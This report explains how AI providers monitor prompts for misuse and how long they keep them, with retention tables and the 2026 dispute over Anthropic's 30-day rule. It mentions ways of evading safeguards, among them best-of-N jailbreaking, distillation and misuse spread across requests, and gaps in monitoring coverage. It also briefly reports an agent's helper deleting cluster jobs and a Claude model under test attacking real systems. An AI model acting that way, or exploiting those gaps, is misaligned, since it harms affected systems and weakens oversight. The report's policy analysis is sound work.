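# Monitoring AI use for misuse without building a surveillance archive

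## How prompts are logged and checked for misuse

A large language model is a program that produces text or code in reply to what a user types. Most people use one over the internet through a provider, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Microsoft that runs the model on its own computers. The user's prompts and the model's outputs make up the content of the conversation. Because every prompt passes through the provider's machines, the provider can check it for signs of crime or other misuse and keep a copy to check again later. People type medical worries, unfinished contracts and company source code into these systems. A stored copy can help catch a fraudster, but courts, police, thieves or the provider's own product team can also use it.

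### What providers look for

Much of the misuse is old-fashioned fraud. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) describes accounts that OpenAI banned for romance scams and for cybercrime in which users posed as a dating agency, law firms and US officials. OpenAI also banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement and to influence operations, including a smear campaign against Japan's first woman prime minister. Nimmo (2025), writing for OpenAI, counted more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted since February 2024, and found that most attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster. This makes detection harder, because a letter from an invented law firm reads much like one from a real firm.

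Providers also look for malware, help with weapons, planned violence, images of child sexual abuse and attempts to get around the safeguards. Sometimes the customer is the victim. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes attackers who stole a business's login credentials and used the model in its name.

### A business request

Businesses usually reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another. For example, a law firm's tool might send a contract to an OpenAI model with instructions to find the risky clauses.

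Automated checks run while the request is in progress, usually with a classifier, a model that scores a request or conversation for a type of harm. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, says in its documentation that it evaluates prompts and outputs in real time and filters out those that exceed a set threshold, and that the classifiers store none of the text.

After the model answers, OpenAI may keep two copies of the contract. One is application state, the data a feature needs in order to work, such as the earlier turns of a conversation that the next request will continue. Whether this copy exists depends on a choice the firm's programmers made, perhaps without considering privacy. OpenAI's older chat interface normally stores no application state, while its newer Responses interface stores it by default. The other copy is in the abuse-monitoring log, which OpenAI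 keeps to enforce its usage rules. This log can hold the prompt, the output and metadata (data about the request other than its text), including the classifier's results. OpenAI logs nearly every kind of API request by default and deletes the logs within 30 days, unless the law or the need to prevent harm requires keeping them longer.

If a request raises no suspicion, the process ends when its log expires. If Microsoft's system finds signs of repeated abuse, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and outputs for review. Other AI models read the sample first, and people step in where necessary. Human reviewers can open only content that the system has flagged as a possible breach of the rules or that belongs to a suspicious pattern. They retrieve it by request number from a secured workstation after a manager approves.

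The consequences fall on the customer as a whole. Google may ask a business to explain flagged prompts, and may suspend it if the behavior continues. Anthropic bases its warnings on the amount of violating behavior across a customer's entire API account, so a few reckless users of the contract tool could lead to a warning for the whole firm.

### A consumer chat

When someone asks ChatGPT how to frighten a former business partner, for example, OpenAI's automated tools examine the prompt, any uploads and the reply. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company typically responds to a problem with a warning or a blocked answer, and bans for egregious behavior are rare.

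The chat then stays in the user's history until the user deletes it, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Deletion removes it from the account immediately and from OpenAI's systems within 30 days, unless OpenAI has already unlinked it from the account or must keep it for security or legal reasons. The history is there for the user's convenience, but investigators can also read it.

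OpenAI also runs detection over content and behavior. Its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists the tools as classifiers, blocklists, reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before they answer) and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. When one of these raises a flag, a trained reviewer reads the exchange along with the surrounding conversation and any relevant behavior over time. OpenAI says it involves a person because automated systems can pick up a worrying signal and miss the intent behind it. The reviewer of the business-partner chat might find that the user is writing a thriller, or might find a street address and a date that could point to a real plan.

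The reviewer can then dismiss the case, pass it up for closer study or find a violation. OpenAI aims to ban serious violators and their other accounts immediately, and tries to stop them from opening new ones. It notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Banned users can appeal.

Anthropic reports that in the second half of 2025 it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. About 3% of appeals succeeded, but this is not an error rate, because most banned users never appealed. Anthropic also bans people for signing up from an unsupported country, which involves no harmful conversation.

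### Checks at once and checks later

Only a check made during the conversation can stop the answer. *Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes classifiers that detect likely attempts to produce spam or malware and can trigger extra instructions that steer Claude, the company's model, away from a harmful reply. In a narrow set of cases, the system blocks the reply. Classifiers that act this early must be fast, and they have to process trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) with little computing power to spare and without disturbing harmless users.

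Later checks can take more time and cover many interactions at once. For suspected cyber misuse, and for the feature that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and then analyzes the summaries together. This can expose an automated influence campaign whose individual messages all look innocent. People review the users this method flags, and Anthropic acts only on confirmed violations. Its investigators also compare an account's activity with typical use and check it against outside threat reports. In a passage Gizmodo quoted, OpenAI likewise describes a focus on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions."

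All of this requires keeping some record of earlier requests, whether the full text, a summary or only a score, and how much to keep is the hardest question in the dispute.

### Scanning, storing, reading and training

Discussions of AI and privacy tend to confuse four separate acts. Scanning means that an automated system examines content as it passes through. Storing, which the industry calls retention, means that the provider keeps a copy after answering. Reading here means that a person opens the conversation. Training means that the provider uses the conversation to adjust a model's behavior.

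Prompts that are not used for training may still be stored. OpenAI has not trained on API data by default since March 2023, but it still keeps an abuse-monitoring log under the law firm's contract. ChatGPT's temporary chats stay out of the user's history and out of training, but OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. In Google's Gemini app, turning off Keep Activity takes future chats out of training, unless the user sends feedback. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says the company still holds those chats for 72 hours, and that human reviewers may help check them for safety.

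A court order in The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI changed what the company had to store. OpenAI accurately told customers that the order did not affect its training policies. Anyone who had relied on the training setting for privacy would have missed the change in storage.

People may still read a user's chats after the user opts out of training. OpenAI lets authorized staff or contractors open consumer content for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models. Opting out removes only the last reason. OpenAI logs every such access.

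A provider can also store conversations that nobody ordinarily reads. Anthropic does this with its Covered Models, which it considers capable enough to require 30-day retention by default. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that no employee can read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can gain access, for instance after a flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access. These controls protect conversations from curious employees, but they offer weaker protection against a court order because the text still exists.

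Under zero data retention (ZDR), which providers offer mostly to approved business customers, the provider keeps neither the prompt nor the response. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its staff cannot review the content, but automated safety systems still evaluate each interaction. Monitoring therefore has to finish by the time the request does. Much of the policing also passes to the customer, whom OpenAI holds responsible for its own users' conduct.

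Zero data retention (ZDR) also has exceptions. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers under these agreements, so a record that a request looked dangerous can remain after the text is deleted. It may also keep flagged content itself for up to two years, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. OpenAI keeps images that its scanners flag as possible child sexual abuse, which the law requires it to report when the abuse is apparent. ZDR also doesn't cover features that need storage, such as a file library. Anthropic does not offer ZDR on its consumer plans.

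### When a log becomes a surveillance archive

Critics of prompt logging fear a surveillance archive, and the term needs a definition tight enough that a log can fail to meet it. Four features make one:

- It covers everyone by default, suspect or not.
- It identifies people, so that a searcher can get from the text to its writer.
- It lasts long enough for someone to come back with a question that nobody had in mind at the time of collection.
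- Its uses are open-ended, because nobody fixed them when the text came in.

Duration is a matter of degree, and the other features are too, to some extent. Real logs tend to have some of these features but not all.

Google Cloud, which rents models to businesses, keeps two kinds of log. For ordinary models, Google may record a customer's prompts only after a classifier detects suspicious activity. This log identifies the customer, and Google can keep it for up to 90 days, solely to decide whether the customer broke the rules. For outside models that Google classes as "Advanced AI", including Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, it logs every prompt and response, whether or not it suspects misuse, and keeps them for up to 30 days. Google limits this log to abuse monitoring too.

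The Gemini app takes nearly the opposite approach. Google's reviewers read only a subset of chats, and Google removes the link to the user's account before it sends a chat to outside contractors. That step does not remove a name or diagnosis that the user typed into the chat, and Google asks people not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original, and can use them for broad purposes, including improving its services and AI models.

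Ordinary chat history, which few users think of as monitoring, comes closer to the full definition than either of these. ChatGPT saves regular chats to the user's account by default and keeps them until the user deletes them, and OpenAI may open them for any of the four reasons above. Chat history differs from a surveillance archive mainly in that the user wants it and can delete it.

Providers have not settled on one way to monitor for misuse without building a surveillance archive, and four positions have emerged. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* presented the two companies as rivals on this issue, though Anthropic has since announced a system similar to OpenAI's.

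One approach is to keep prompts for a fixed time, as Anthropic does with its Covered Models, so that automated systems can compare many requests before the provider deletes them. A second is to keep nothing and rely on checks made while each request is being processed. A third is to study only summaries of many similar conversations, which leave out the details of any one of them. A fourth is to run automated checks on stored conversations that the provider's staff cannot read. These checks pass on only a warning, which goes to the provider in OpenAI's design and to the customer in Anthropic's.

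## What AI providers keep, and for how long

As of December 2026, no ordinary personal account with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini comes with a promise to store nothing. Zero data retention (ZDR) has never applied to ChatGPT's personal plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Anthropic does not offer it on Claude's personal plans either, and Google keeps even temporary Gemini chats for 72 hours. Businesses can negotiate stricter limits on retention, but what they get depends on the model, the cloud company that supplies it and the type of contract. They had less room to negotiate over the most capable models by the end of 2026 than at the start.

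### Personal accounts

ChatGPT keeps saved chats until they are deleted, and archiving one doesn't start the 30-day deletion period. If a user saves a temporary chat, it becomes a regular chat and is kept the same way. Files can outlast the conversation because OpenAI treats anything saved to the Library, ChatGPT's file store, as a separate item. If a user uploads a medical report and later deletes the chat, the report may remain on OpenAI's servers.

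OpenAI sets no maximum retention period for chats that it has unlinked from the account or must keep for security or legal reasons. Its consumer help articles also list no retention period for chats that its safety systems flag, so a user who is warned by mistake can't tell when OpenAI will delete the record.

OpenAI has paid contractors to read some ChatGPT conversations, as its terms allow. The news site 404 Media exposed the practice, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI paid contractors to read ChatGPT conversations* (September 2026). OpenAI says it may send selected portions of content to service providers for safety work and for data annotation, in which people label examples.

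Claude's personal plans also keep chats until the user deletes them and then clear them within 30 days. The longer periods that people often quote for Claude are accurate. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets out four of them:

- up to two years for the prompts and outputs of a chat that its automated systems flag as breaking its rules
- up to seven years for the safety scores that its classifiers gave to such a chat
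- up to five years, without the user's identity attached, for chats that the user lets Anthropic train on
- five years for data connected with feedback, including a press of the thumbs-up button

An automated flag is enough to start Anthropic's two-year retention period for text and its seven-year period for scores. Anthropic states no exception for a flag that a reviewer later dismisses. After the text is deleted, Anthropic may keep the score for another five years with nothing left to check it against.

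The five-year retention period for training covers only chats that the user starts or resumes after turning on the training setting. Turning it off stops future use, but Anthropic cannot remove the data from models it has already trained. Anthropic does not train on Incognito chats, whatever the setting.

Anthropic's promises about training are not quite consistent. In its retention article, it says that once a user turns off model improvement, it will not use that person's old or new chats for future training. But a clause in its privacy policy, as copied by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, lets it use flagged conversations for model improvement even after an opt-out. Anthropic may be using "training" more narrowly in one document than in the other. If the clause still stands, a cautious user should assume that the opt-out does not cover flagged chats.

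Gemini is the only one of the three whose saved chats are deleted automatically by default. Google deletes them after 18 months, and the user can change that to 3 months, 36 months or never.

Users who want a shorter record can turn off Keep Activity or start a temporary chat. Either way, Google keeps the chat linked to the account for 72 hours. If a user sends feedback, Google also collects up to the last 24 hours of their chats, and it may keep what reviewers read for up to three years, unlinked from the account. Neither option stops Google from turning chats into anonymized data to improve its services.

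Google doesn't explain whether a temporary chat that a safety reviewer has read falls under the 72-hour limit or the three-year period for reviewed chats.

| Provider and product | What it stores | Default period | Period if flagged | Who may read it | How to opt out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT, saved chats | Chats; saved files separately | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | No stated limit | Authorized staff and contractors, for four stated reasons | Turn off model improvement to stop training; delete chats and files |
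| OpenAI: ChatGPT, temporary chats | A safety copy | Up to 30 days | No stated limit | Authorized staff and contractors | None for the safety copy |
| Anthropic: Claude Free, Pro and Max | Chats and coding sessions | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years in training data if the user allows it | 2 years for text, 7 years for scores | Safety reviewers after a flag | Turn off model improvement; use incognito chats; delete chats |
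| Google: Gemini, Keep Activity on | Chats, uploads and activity data | 18 months | No separate figure; up to 3 years once a person has reviewed the chat | Google reviewers and contractors, for a subset of chats | Shorten the period or turn off Keep Activity |
| Google: Gemini, temporary or Keep Activity off | Chats | 72 hours | Unclear | Reviewers, for safety or after feedback | None for the 72 hours |

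### OpenAI's six arrangements for businesses

The law firm whose tool sends contracts to an OpenAI model could fall under any of six arrangements OpenAI lists for its API. The first is the default 30-day log.

With OpenAI's approval, the firm can move to Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps prompts and outputs out of the log except in rare cases involving images and files. The firm can still use every feature that stores data, so OpenAI may keep the contract as application state.

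ZDR treats the log the same way but also prevents some application state from being stored. If one of the firm's programmers asks OpenAI's main chat interfaces to store a response, OpenAI ignores the instruction.

OpenAI's documentation is most likely to mislead readers about application state. A summary table lists the newer Responses interface as storing none, with a pointer to exceptions further down. The first exception is that OpenAI stores responses for at least 30 days by default, which a programmer who reads only the table would miss.

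Under zero data retention (ZDR) with Private Safety Processing, the customer firm keeps the content in storage it controls, and OpenAI runs automated checks on that content without letting OpenAI staff read it.

The firm cannot choose the two remaining arrangements. OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring for particular customers, if it notifies them in writing beforehand. It can then apply one of two substitutes:

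- Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI used to call Eyes Off, puts the customer's content in encrypted logs on infrastructure that OpenAI manages. People don't review it unless the law requires them to.
- Safety Retention lets OpenAI keep content that its classifiers mark as a possible violation, and lets people read it. Other content is unaffected.

OpenAI requires Safety Retention to be "reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk activity", but does not define severe risk activity. Its only condition for Private Retention is written notice, and it doesn't say how much notice a customer will get. It gives no storage period for either, though it refers readers to an appendix of its technical white paper for more on Private Retention. OpenAI is also unclear about how much it stores under Private Retention. In its main description, it says without qualification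 that it keeps customer content, but in its entry for one newer interface, which follows the same policy, it mentions only flagged content and a sample of requests.

When OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in August 2026, it described ZDR as "a clear promise". But OpenAI has reserved the right to end ZDR for a particular customer on a particular model. The customer could then move its work to another model and keep ZDR, though this would be harder for a firm that had built its tool around one model.

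A business may also need one of these arrangements to store its data in a particular region. OpenAI, for example, requires customers to have approval for Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR before they can store data in Japan or Canada. In Europe, Private Retention and Safety Retention also qualify.

### Anthropic's ordinary and Covered Models

For most Claude models, Anthropic gives two different accounts of how long it keeps a business's API requests. It says in its developer documentation that it does not retain conversation content by default, but in *How long do you store my organization's data?* it says that it deletes prompts and outputs within 30 days of receiving or generating them, unless the customer has agreed something else, such as zero data retention (ZDR). The second account is more likely to match practice, because customers would have little reason to request ZDR if Anthropic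 stored nothing by default. A business that needs certainty should get the retention period written into its contract.

Employees who chat with Claude through their company's Enterprise plan leave a much longer-lasting record. According to *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*, Anthropic keeps those chats indefinitely unless an owner of the account sets a retention period, which must be at least 30 days. The period restarts whenever someone opens the chat. Chats in a project follow the project's retention period instead, so a sensitive conversation can last for years in a project that colleagues keep using. Anthropic also keeps records for businesses' compliance teams, including an activity feed that goes back six years and transcripts of coding sessions run on employees' own machines, which it stores for six years by default.

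Flagged business chats follow the consumer rule of up to two years for the text and up to seven for the scores.

A stricter 30-day retention requirement applies to Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six: Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, designated in June 2026; their 5.1 versions, designated in August; and their 5.2 versions, designated in November. Anthropic offers the Fable models generally and the Mythos models only to approved partners. The requirement also applies when these models run on other companies' clouds. Nothing changes for users of personal plans, because Anthropic already stored their chats.

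A business with zero data retention (ZDR) gets an error if it sends a request to Claude Fable 5. To use the model, it can turn on 30-day retention for a single workspace, a separate area of its account, and keep ZDR everywhere else. On Microsoft's cloud, it needs a separate subscription instead of a separate workspace.

Providers differ on whether 30 days is a minimum or a maximum. In its list of Covered Models, Anthropic says it keeps content for at least 30 days before automatic deletion, but in its article on retention practices it gives the period simply as 30 days. Google and Amazon both promise to keep content for no more than 30 days when they host the models themselves. Anthropic probably means the same thing in both places, but "at least" would let it keep all content longer without violating its stated policy.

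As a temporary exception to the rule, eligible customers can use the Fable models under ZDR for their own internal business applications until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is ready. That system will let them keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. In the meantime, Anthropic's real-time classifiers keep running, and Anthropic can change or withdraw the exception, including in response to misuse. Anthropic says only that the exception will last "a limited time", but Amazon gives an end date of December 31, 2026 for customers who use Claude through its cloud.

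### The same model through another company's cloud

Many businesses rent models through a cloud company rather than from the model's maker, and the cloud company's rules then determine what happens to the text. Google Cloud stores flagged prompts to ordinary models for 90 days, but by default it exempts customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement. A small company that accepted Google's online terms has no such exemption.

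Google has a separate rule for Google Frontier Models, a category that so far includes only Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive). Under it, Google may log every prompt and response for up to 30 days inside the customer's cloud environment. Google also automatically processes the text into "anonymized shingles", a term it does not explain. In text analysis, shingles are short overlapping runs of words that programs use to match similar documents.

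For customers with master agreements, Google can store these logs for up to 30 days. No one at Google reviews them, and Google describes them as meeting zero data retention (ZDR) standards. OpenAI and Anthropic use the same term to mean that they don't store the text at all, so a buyer comparing the three companies could wrongly assume that Google doesn't either.

Google keeps a 30-day log for outside models it classes as Advanced AI. The log covers OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models, as well as Claude Fable and Mythos. Google lists no exemption through a master agreement. A customer is exempt only if the model's maker offers zero data retention (ZDR) for that model and approves the project. Google also will not encrypt these logs with customer-managed keys, which the customer holds and without which nobody can read the data.

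Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers the same OpenAI models through Bedrock, its service for renting AI models, but keeps only the traffic that its classifiers flag, for up to 30 days, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. A contract that the classifiers don't flag would therefore leave a 30-day record at Google Cloud but none in Bedrock's abuse logs, even if it were sent to the same OpenAI model.

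For Claude Fable, AWS keeps everything for up to 30 days, and the customer must first choose a setting that allows AWS staff to review its content. AWS's *Data retention* describes the other main settings as "none", under which AWS stores nothing, and "default", which follows each model's own policy. If a customer chooses "none" and calls a Fable model, Bedrock blocks the request. Allowing review for Fable does not make other models start storing text. The setting applies to one region at a time, so a company that wants to forbid storage in both Virginia and Frankfurt has to do so in each.

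In one of its two articles, AWS says that its staff may review Fable content "on any request", but in the other it limits possible human review to traffic that a classifier has flagged. AWS gives an end date for the temporary ZDR option for Fable 5 and 5.1, but not for the newer 5.2.

Within months, AWS changed who receives the stored text. An earlier version of the same documentation shows that in June 2026 AWS required customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to let it share their data with the model's maker. AWS now says it shares no customer content with model makers and keeps the old setting only so that existing accounts continue to work.

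It is unclear whether Google Cloud shares customers' data from Covered Models with Anthropic. Google says customers must allow it to share Fable 5 and Mythos 5 data with Anthropic, while Anthropic says data from Covered Models stays in Google's environment. Google's instruction may be out of date, since it names only these first two Covered Models, but customers who agreed to it have still given permission.

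Microsoft's terms are less clear. Singh (2025), a Microsoft employee answering a customer's question in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, wrote that Microsoft keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to detect abuse. A Microsoft blog post instead describes capturing a sample of prompts and outputs if the company's systems flag possible violations. Both could be true if Microsoft holds everything briefly and copies a sample for its reviewers. Neither source establishes what Microsoft stores in December 2026, and Singh's answer is almost two years old.

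Microsoft also uses the name Modified Abuse Monitoring, but on Azure, its cloud, this is the only route to zero data retention (ZDR). According to an answer on Microsoft's support forum, customers usually need a managed account, the kind large organizations have. Microsoft warns in its documentation that abuse detection may be less accurate without human review.

| Provider and product | What it stores | Default period | Period if flagged | Who may read it | How to opt out |
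|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: API, default | Prompts, outputs, metadata | Up to 30 days | Longer if necessary to prevent harm | OpenAI, to enforce its usage rules | Apply for Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR |
| OpenAI: Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR | No content in the abuse log | None | None, except suspected child abuse images | Reviewers, for those images only | Already an opt-out |
| OpenAI: ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Content in storage the customer controls | Not given | Not given | Automated systems | Not needed; the customer chooses it |
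| OpenAI: Private Retention | Content in encrypted OpenAI logs | Not given | Not given | No person, unless the law requires it | Use another model |
| OpenAI: Safety Retention | Flagged content | None for unflagged content | Not given | OpenAI reviewers | Use another model |
| Anthropic: API, ordinary models | Prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days | 2 years for text, 7 years for scores | Safety reviewers after a flag | Request ZDR |
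| Anthropic: Covered Models | Prompts and outputs | 30 days | 2 years for text, 7 years for scores | A small approved group, with a log of each access | Temporary ZDR for eligible customers |
| Anthropic: Claude Enterprise | Chats, projects, artifacts | Indefinite | 2 years for text, 7 years for scores | Safety reviewers after a flag | Owner sets a period of 30 days or more |
| Google: Google Cloud, ordinary models | Flagged prompts only | None | Up to 90 days | Authorized employees | Master agreement |
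| Google: Google Frontier Models | Prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | No separate period | Employees, for flagged prompts; no one under a master agreement | Master agreement ends human review, not logging |
| Google: Advanced AI | Prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | No separate period | Authorized employees, for flagged prompts | ZDR, if the model's maker approves |
| AWS: Bedrock, Claude Fable | Prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days | No separate period | AWS staff | Temporary ZDR for eligible customers |
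| AWS: Bedrock, most OpenAI models | Flagged traffic only | None | Up to 30 days | Automated systems | Request ZDR |
| Singh, for Microsoft: Azure OpenAI | Prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days, as of 2025 | No separate period | Microsoft reviewers, for a flagged sample | Apply for Modified Abuse Monitoring |

### What remains under "zero"

Every ZDR arrangement has exceptions, some of them large. The firmest exception is for suspected images of child sexual abuse. OpenAI's applies even under Private Retention, and a person reviews the images it keeps. AWS may also store what it flags, but only to decide whether the material is illegal, and it may report the customer to the authorities.

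Legal orders are the least predictable exception. Anthropic reserves the right to keep data under zero data retention (ZDR) where the law requires it. Such a duty can arise abruptly, as the order in The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI shows. OpenAI told customers that it was complying with the order while challenging it in court, so the storage requirement took effect before the dispute over it was settled.

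Metadata is the exception that providers describe most vaguely. Zero data retention (ZDR) removes "customer content" from OpenAI's log. OpenAI uses that term for prompts and outputs, so the classifier results may stay in the log. OpenAI does not state a separate storage period for those results. It also collects account details and usage statistics, which it may store outside the region the customer chose for its data.

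Anthropic is more exact, specifying a seven-year retention period for the scores of flagged chats and listing no exception for ZDR customers. It may also retain productivity statistics from businesses that use Claude Code, its programming assistant, under ZDR if they have switched on metrics logging.

Even without seeing any prompts, an investigator could learn something about a company from a series of high scores for attempted cyberattacks tied to its account over several years. A provider can limit this by storing less precise metadata. For example, Google stores a Gemini user's location with the chat only as an area larger than three square kilometers that contains at least 1,000 users.

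Product features that store data are the exception most likely to surprise a careful business. OpenAI stores its response to a long background task on disk for roughly ten minutes, and it may keep encrypted fragments of its calculations on a prompt for up to 24 hours to speed up later requests. Files, searchable document stores and saved conversations stay with OpenAI until the customer deletes them, even if the customer has ZDR.

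Anthropic keeps batch jobs, which group many requests for later processing, for 29 days. If the law firm's programmers sent a thousand contracts overnight as a batch, Anthropic would keep all of them for that long despite the firm's ZDR agreement. If the tool passes text on to an outside service, that service's retention rules apply to it instead of either company's terms.

If a customer with a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement uses a feature that the agreement does not cover, Anthropic does not block the request. It treats using the feature as a choice to step outside the agreement for that data. If a customer who handles patient records under US health-privacy law uses a feature that their agreement does not cover, Anthropic's system usually rejects the request and names the feature.

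## The case for keeping prompts for a limited time

Providers make exceptions to zero data retention (ZDR) because they sometimes need to look back at what a customer sent. Supporters of limited retention think that, with the most capable models, providers need to be able to do this for every customer. They want providers to store every conversation for a short, fixed period and then delete it. During that period, software could search the stored conversations, and a few people could open one for a stated reason. Anthropic has taken this position further than its main rivals, and it experienced the drawbacks in the summer of 2026.

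### What a record makes possible

Some attacks are nearly invisible in any one request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. One variation may look like a clumsy question, but hundreds together are hard to mistake for anything but an attack. Anthropic gives this as a reason for retention, along with state-sponsored espionage and data extortion. Axios quoted a less obvious example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in another asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question could come from the company's own security team. OpenAI opposes Anthropic's rule, so its agreement that misuse can be hard to see in a single conversation carries some weight. How much history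 a detector needs is a separate question.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is another kind of misuse that depends on quantity. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, Anthropic defined a successful distillation attack as one that collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and clearly improves the attacker's model. Any one of those transcripts could be an ordinary coding question, but a provider might notice the volume from metadata alone, without keeping the text.

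The argument that should appeal most to customers is that stored prompts can help protect them when their accounts or keys are stolen. Anthropic says it has seen attackers use a hijacked account or API key against the customer's own systems and staff, and that it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a related case. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, stole AI keys during their break-ins and used one of them for about three weeks. In that time they compromised a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued attacking a nonprofit they had already breached. A provider with no stored text could have checked each request as it arrived, but could not have compared the thief's activity with the key owner's usual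 activity.

The same threat report casts doubt on Anthropic's choice of which models its rule covers. The operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 ran on Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, except for one case of illicit distillation on a Fable or Mythos model. Yet the 30-day requirement covers only Fable and Mythos. Anthropic chose the report's cases because they were notable, so they are not a full count of misuse. It can also argue that tighter safeguards keep criminals off its strongest models, and that precaution belongs where a missed attack would do the most damage. That argument is reasonable, but it rests on what the models could do, and Anthropic has published no case of using the 30-day log to catch a hacker on Fable.

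Stored prompts also let a provider search past use for problems it did not know to look for at the time. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic did not run the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests on traffic from outside contractors, who rate and write examples for its models. About 50,000 people took part, in some 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic could still review the exchanges with another model, but only because it had stored the transcripts. After setting aside authorized attempts to break the safeguards, it was left with 62 flagged transcripts and found no evidence of worrying misuse in them.

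In another incident that rud.is recounts, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and one of the agent's helpers deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the helper meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to check.

Both examples concern Anthropic's internal activity, which the 30-day rule for customers does not govern. A 30-day window would have lost most of the contractor transcripts before anyone noticed the gap. It would also have lost the transcripts of an April 2026 incident in which a Claude model under test attacked real computer systems. Anthropic found that incident about three months later, after it began reviewing old test transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, complained in a letter to the company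 that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. Stored transcripts are useful only if someone searches them, and according to rud.is, Anthropic's monitors were sampling 0.2% of the type of internal traffic in which the incidents took place.

Keeping the text can also protect the user. Suppose a classifier gives the law firm's contract tool a high score for fraud because a client's file is full of forged invoices. A reviewer would need the file, not just the score, to see that the firm is defending someone and clear the flag. A provider could store only the requests it flags, as Google Cloud does for ordinary models, but the messages that explain a flag often come before it and would already be lost.

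Investigators need the text for much the same reason. In its threat report, Anthropic traced a Russian espionage operation to more than 20 target organizations and found that the hackers had broken into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi in order to reach guests connected with Ukraine. Investigators probably could not have worked that out from scores and timestamps.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic announced the rule on June 9, 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards for cyber and biological requests. The next day, in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), Forrester warned clients that the rule would override any zero-retention agreement for requests to either model, with no way to opt out.

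Anthropic said it would keep prompts to catch new kinds of attack, new jailbreaks and abuse spread over many requests, and to reduce false alarms. It promised not to train new Claude models on the data or use it for anything unrelated to safety. It barred staff from seeing the data by default, logged every review, and let eligible customers hold the encryption keys and see records of access to their data. The system would delete the text automatically after 30 days, except for flagged content and anything the company was legally required to keep.

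The company also published a technical white paper on its threat model, meaning the attacks it expects and intends to guard against. According to Forrester, the paper covers how Anthropic uses and protects the stored data and when it keeps the data past the 30 days. Anthropic linked to the paper from its help article in July but had removed the reference by October.

Some customers refused the data retention terms. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on reasoning puzzles, would not run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Many businesses also declined to use the model. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that Microsoft restricted internal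 use and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models.

Willing attributed this partly to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, but the GDPR does not ban storing data for 30 days. It requires a legal basis and a limited purpose, among other things. Customers told Anthropic about more practical obstacles. A company that lets a new vendor hold its data may have to notify all its customers and amend its contracts with them. Some must also follow rules on who may read certain documents, such as privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. The law firm in the earlier example might have to contact every client before sending a contract to Fable.

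Anthropic had predicted, in a risk report published on August 14 and quoted by Axios, that the retention rule would be unpopular with businesses used to having nothing stored. It also expected the rule to put its own business at real risk, especially if competitors did not follow. It still called the rule essential for detecting attacks that span many requests.

Competitors did not follow, and five days later OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, its automated alternative. In the announcement, which The Next Web quoted, OpenAI argued that compulsory retention conflicts with many organizations' own security duties and can break their promises to the people they serve. It did not name Anthropic, but the target was clear. The next day Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote on X that the company was building something similar with more than 100 customers, according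 to The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*.

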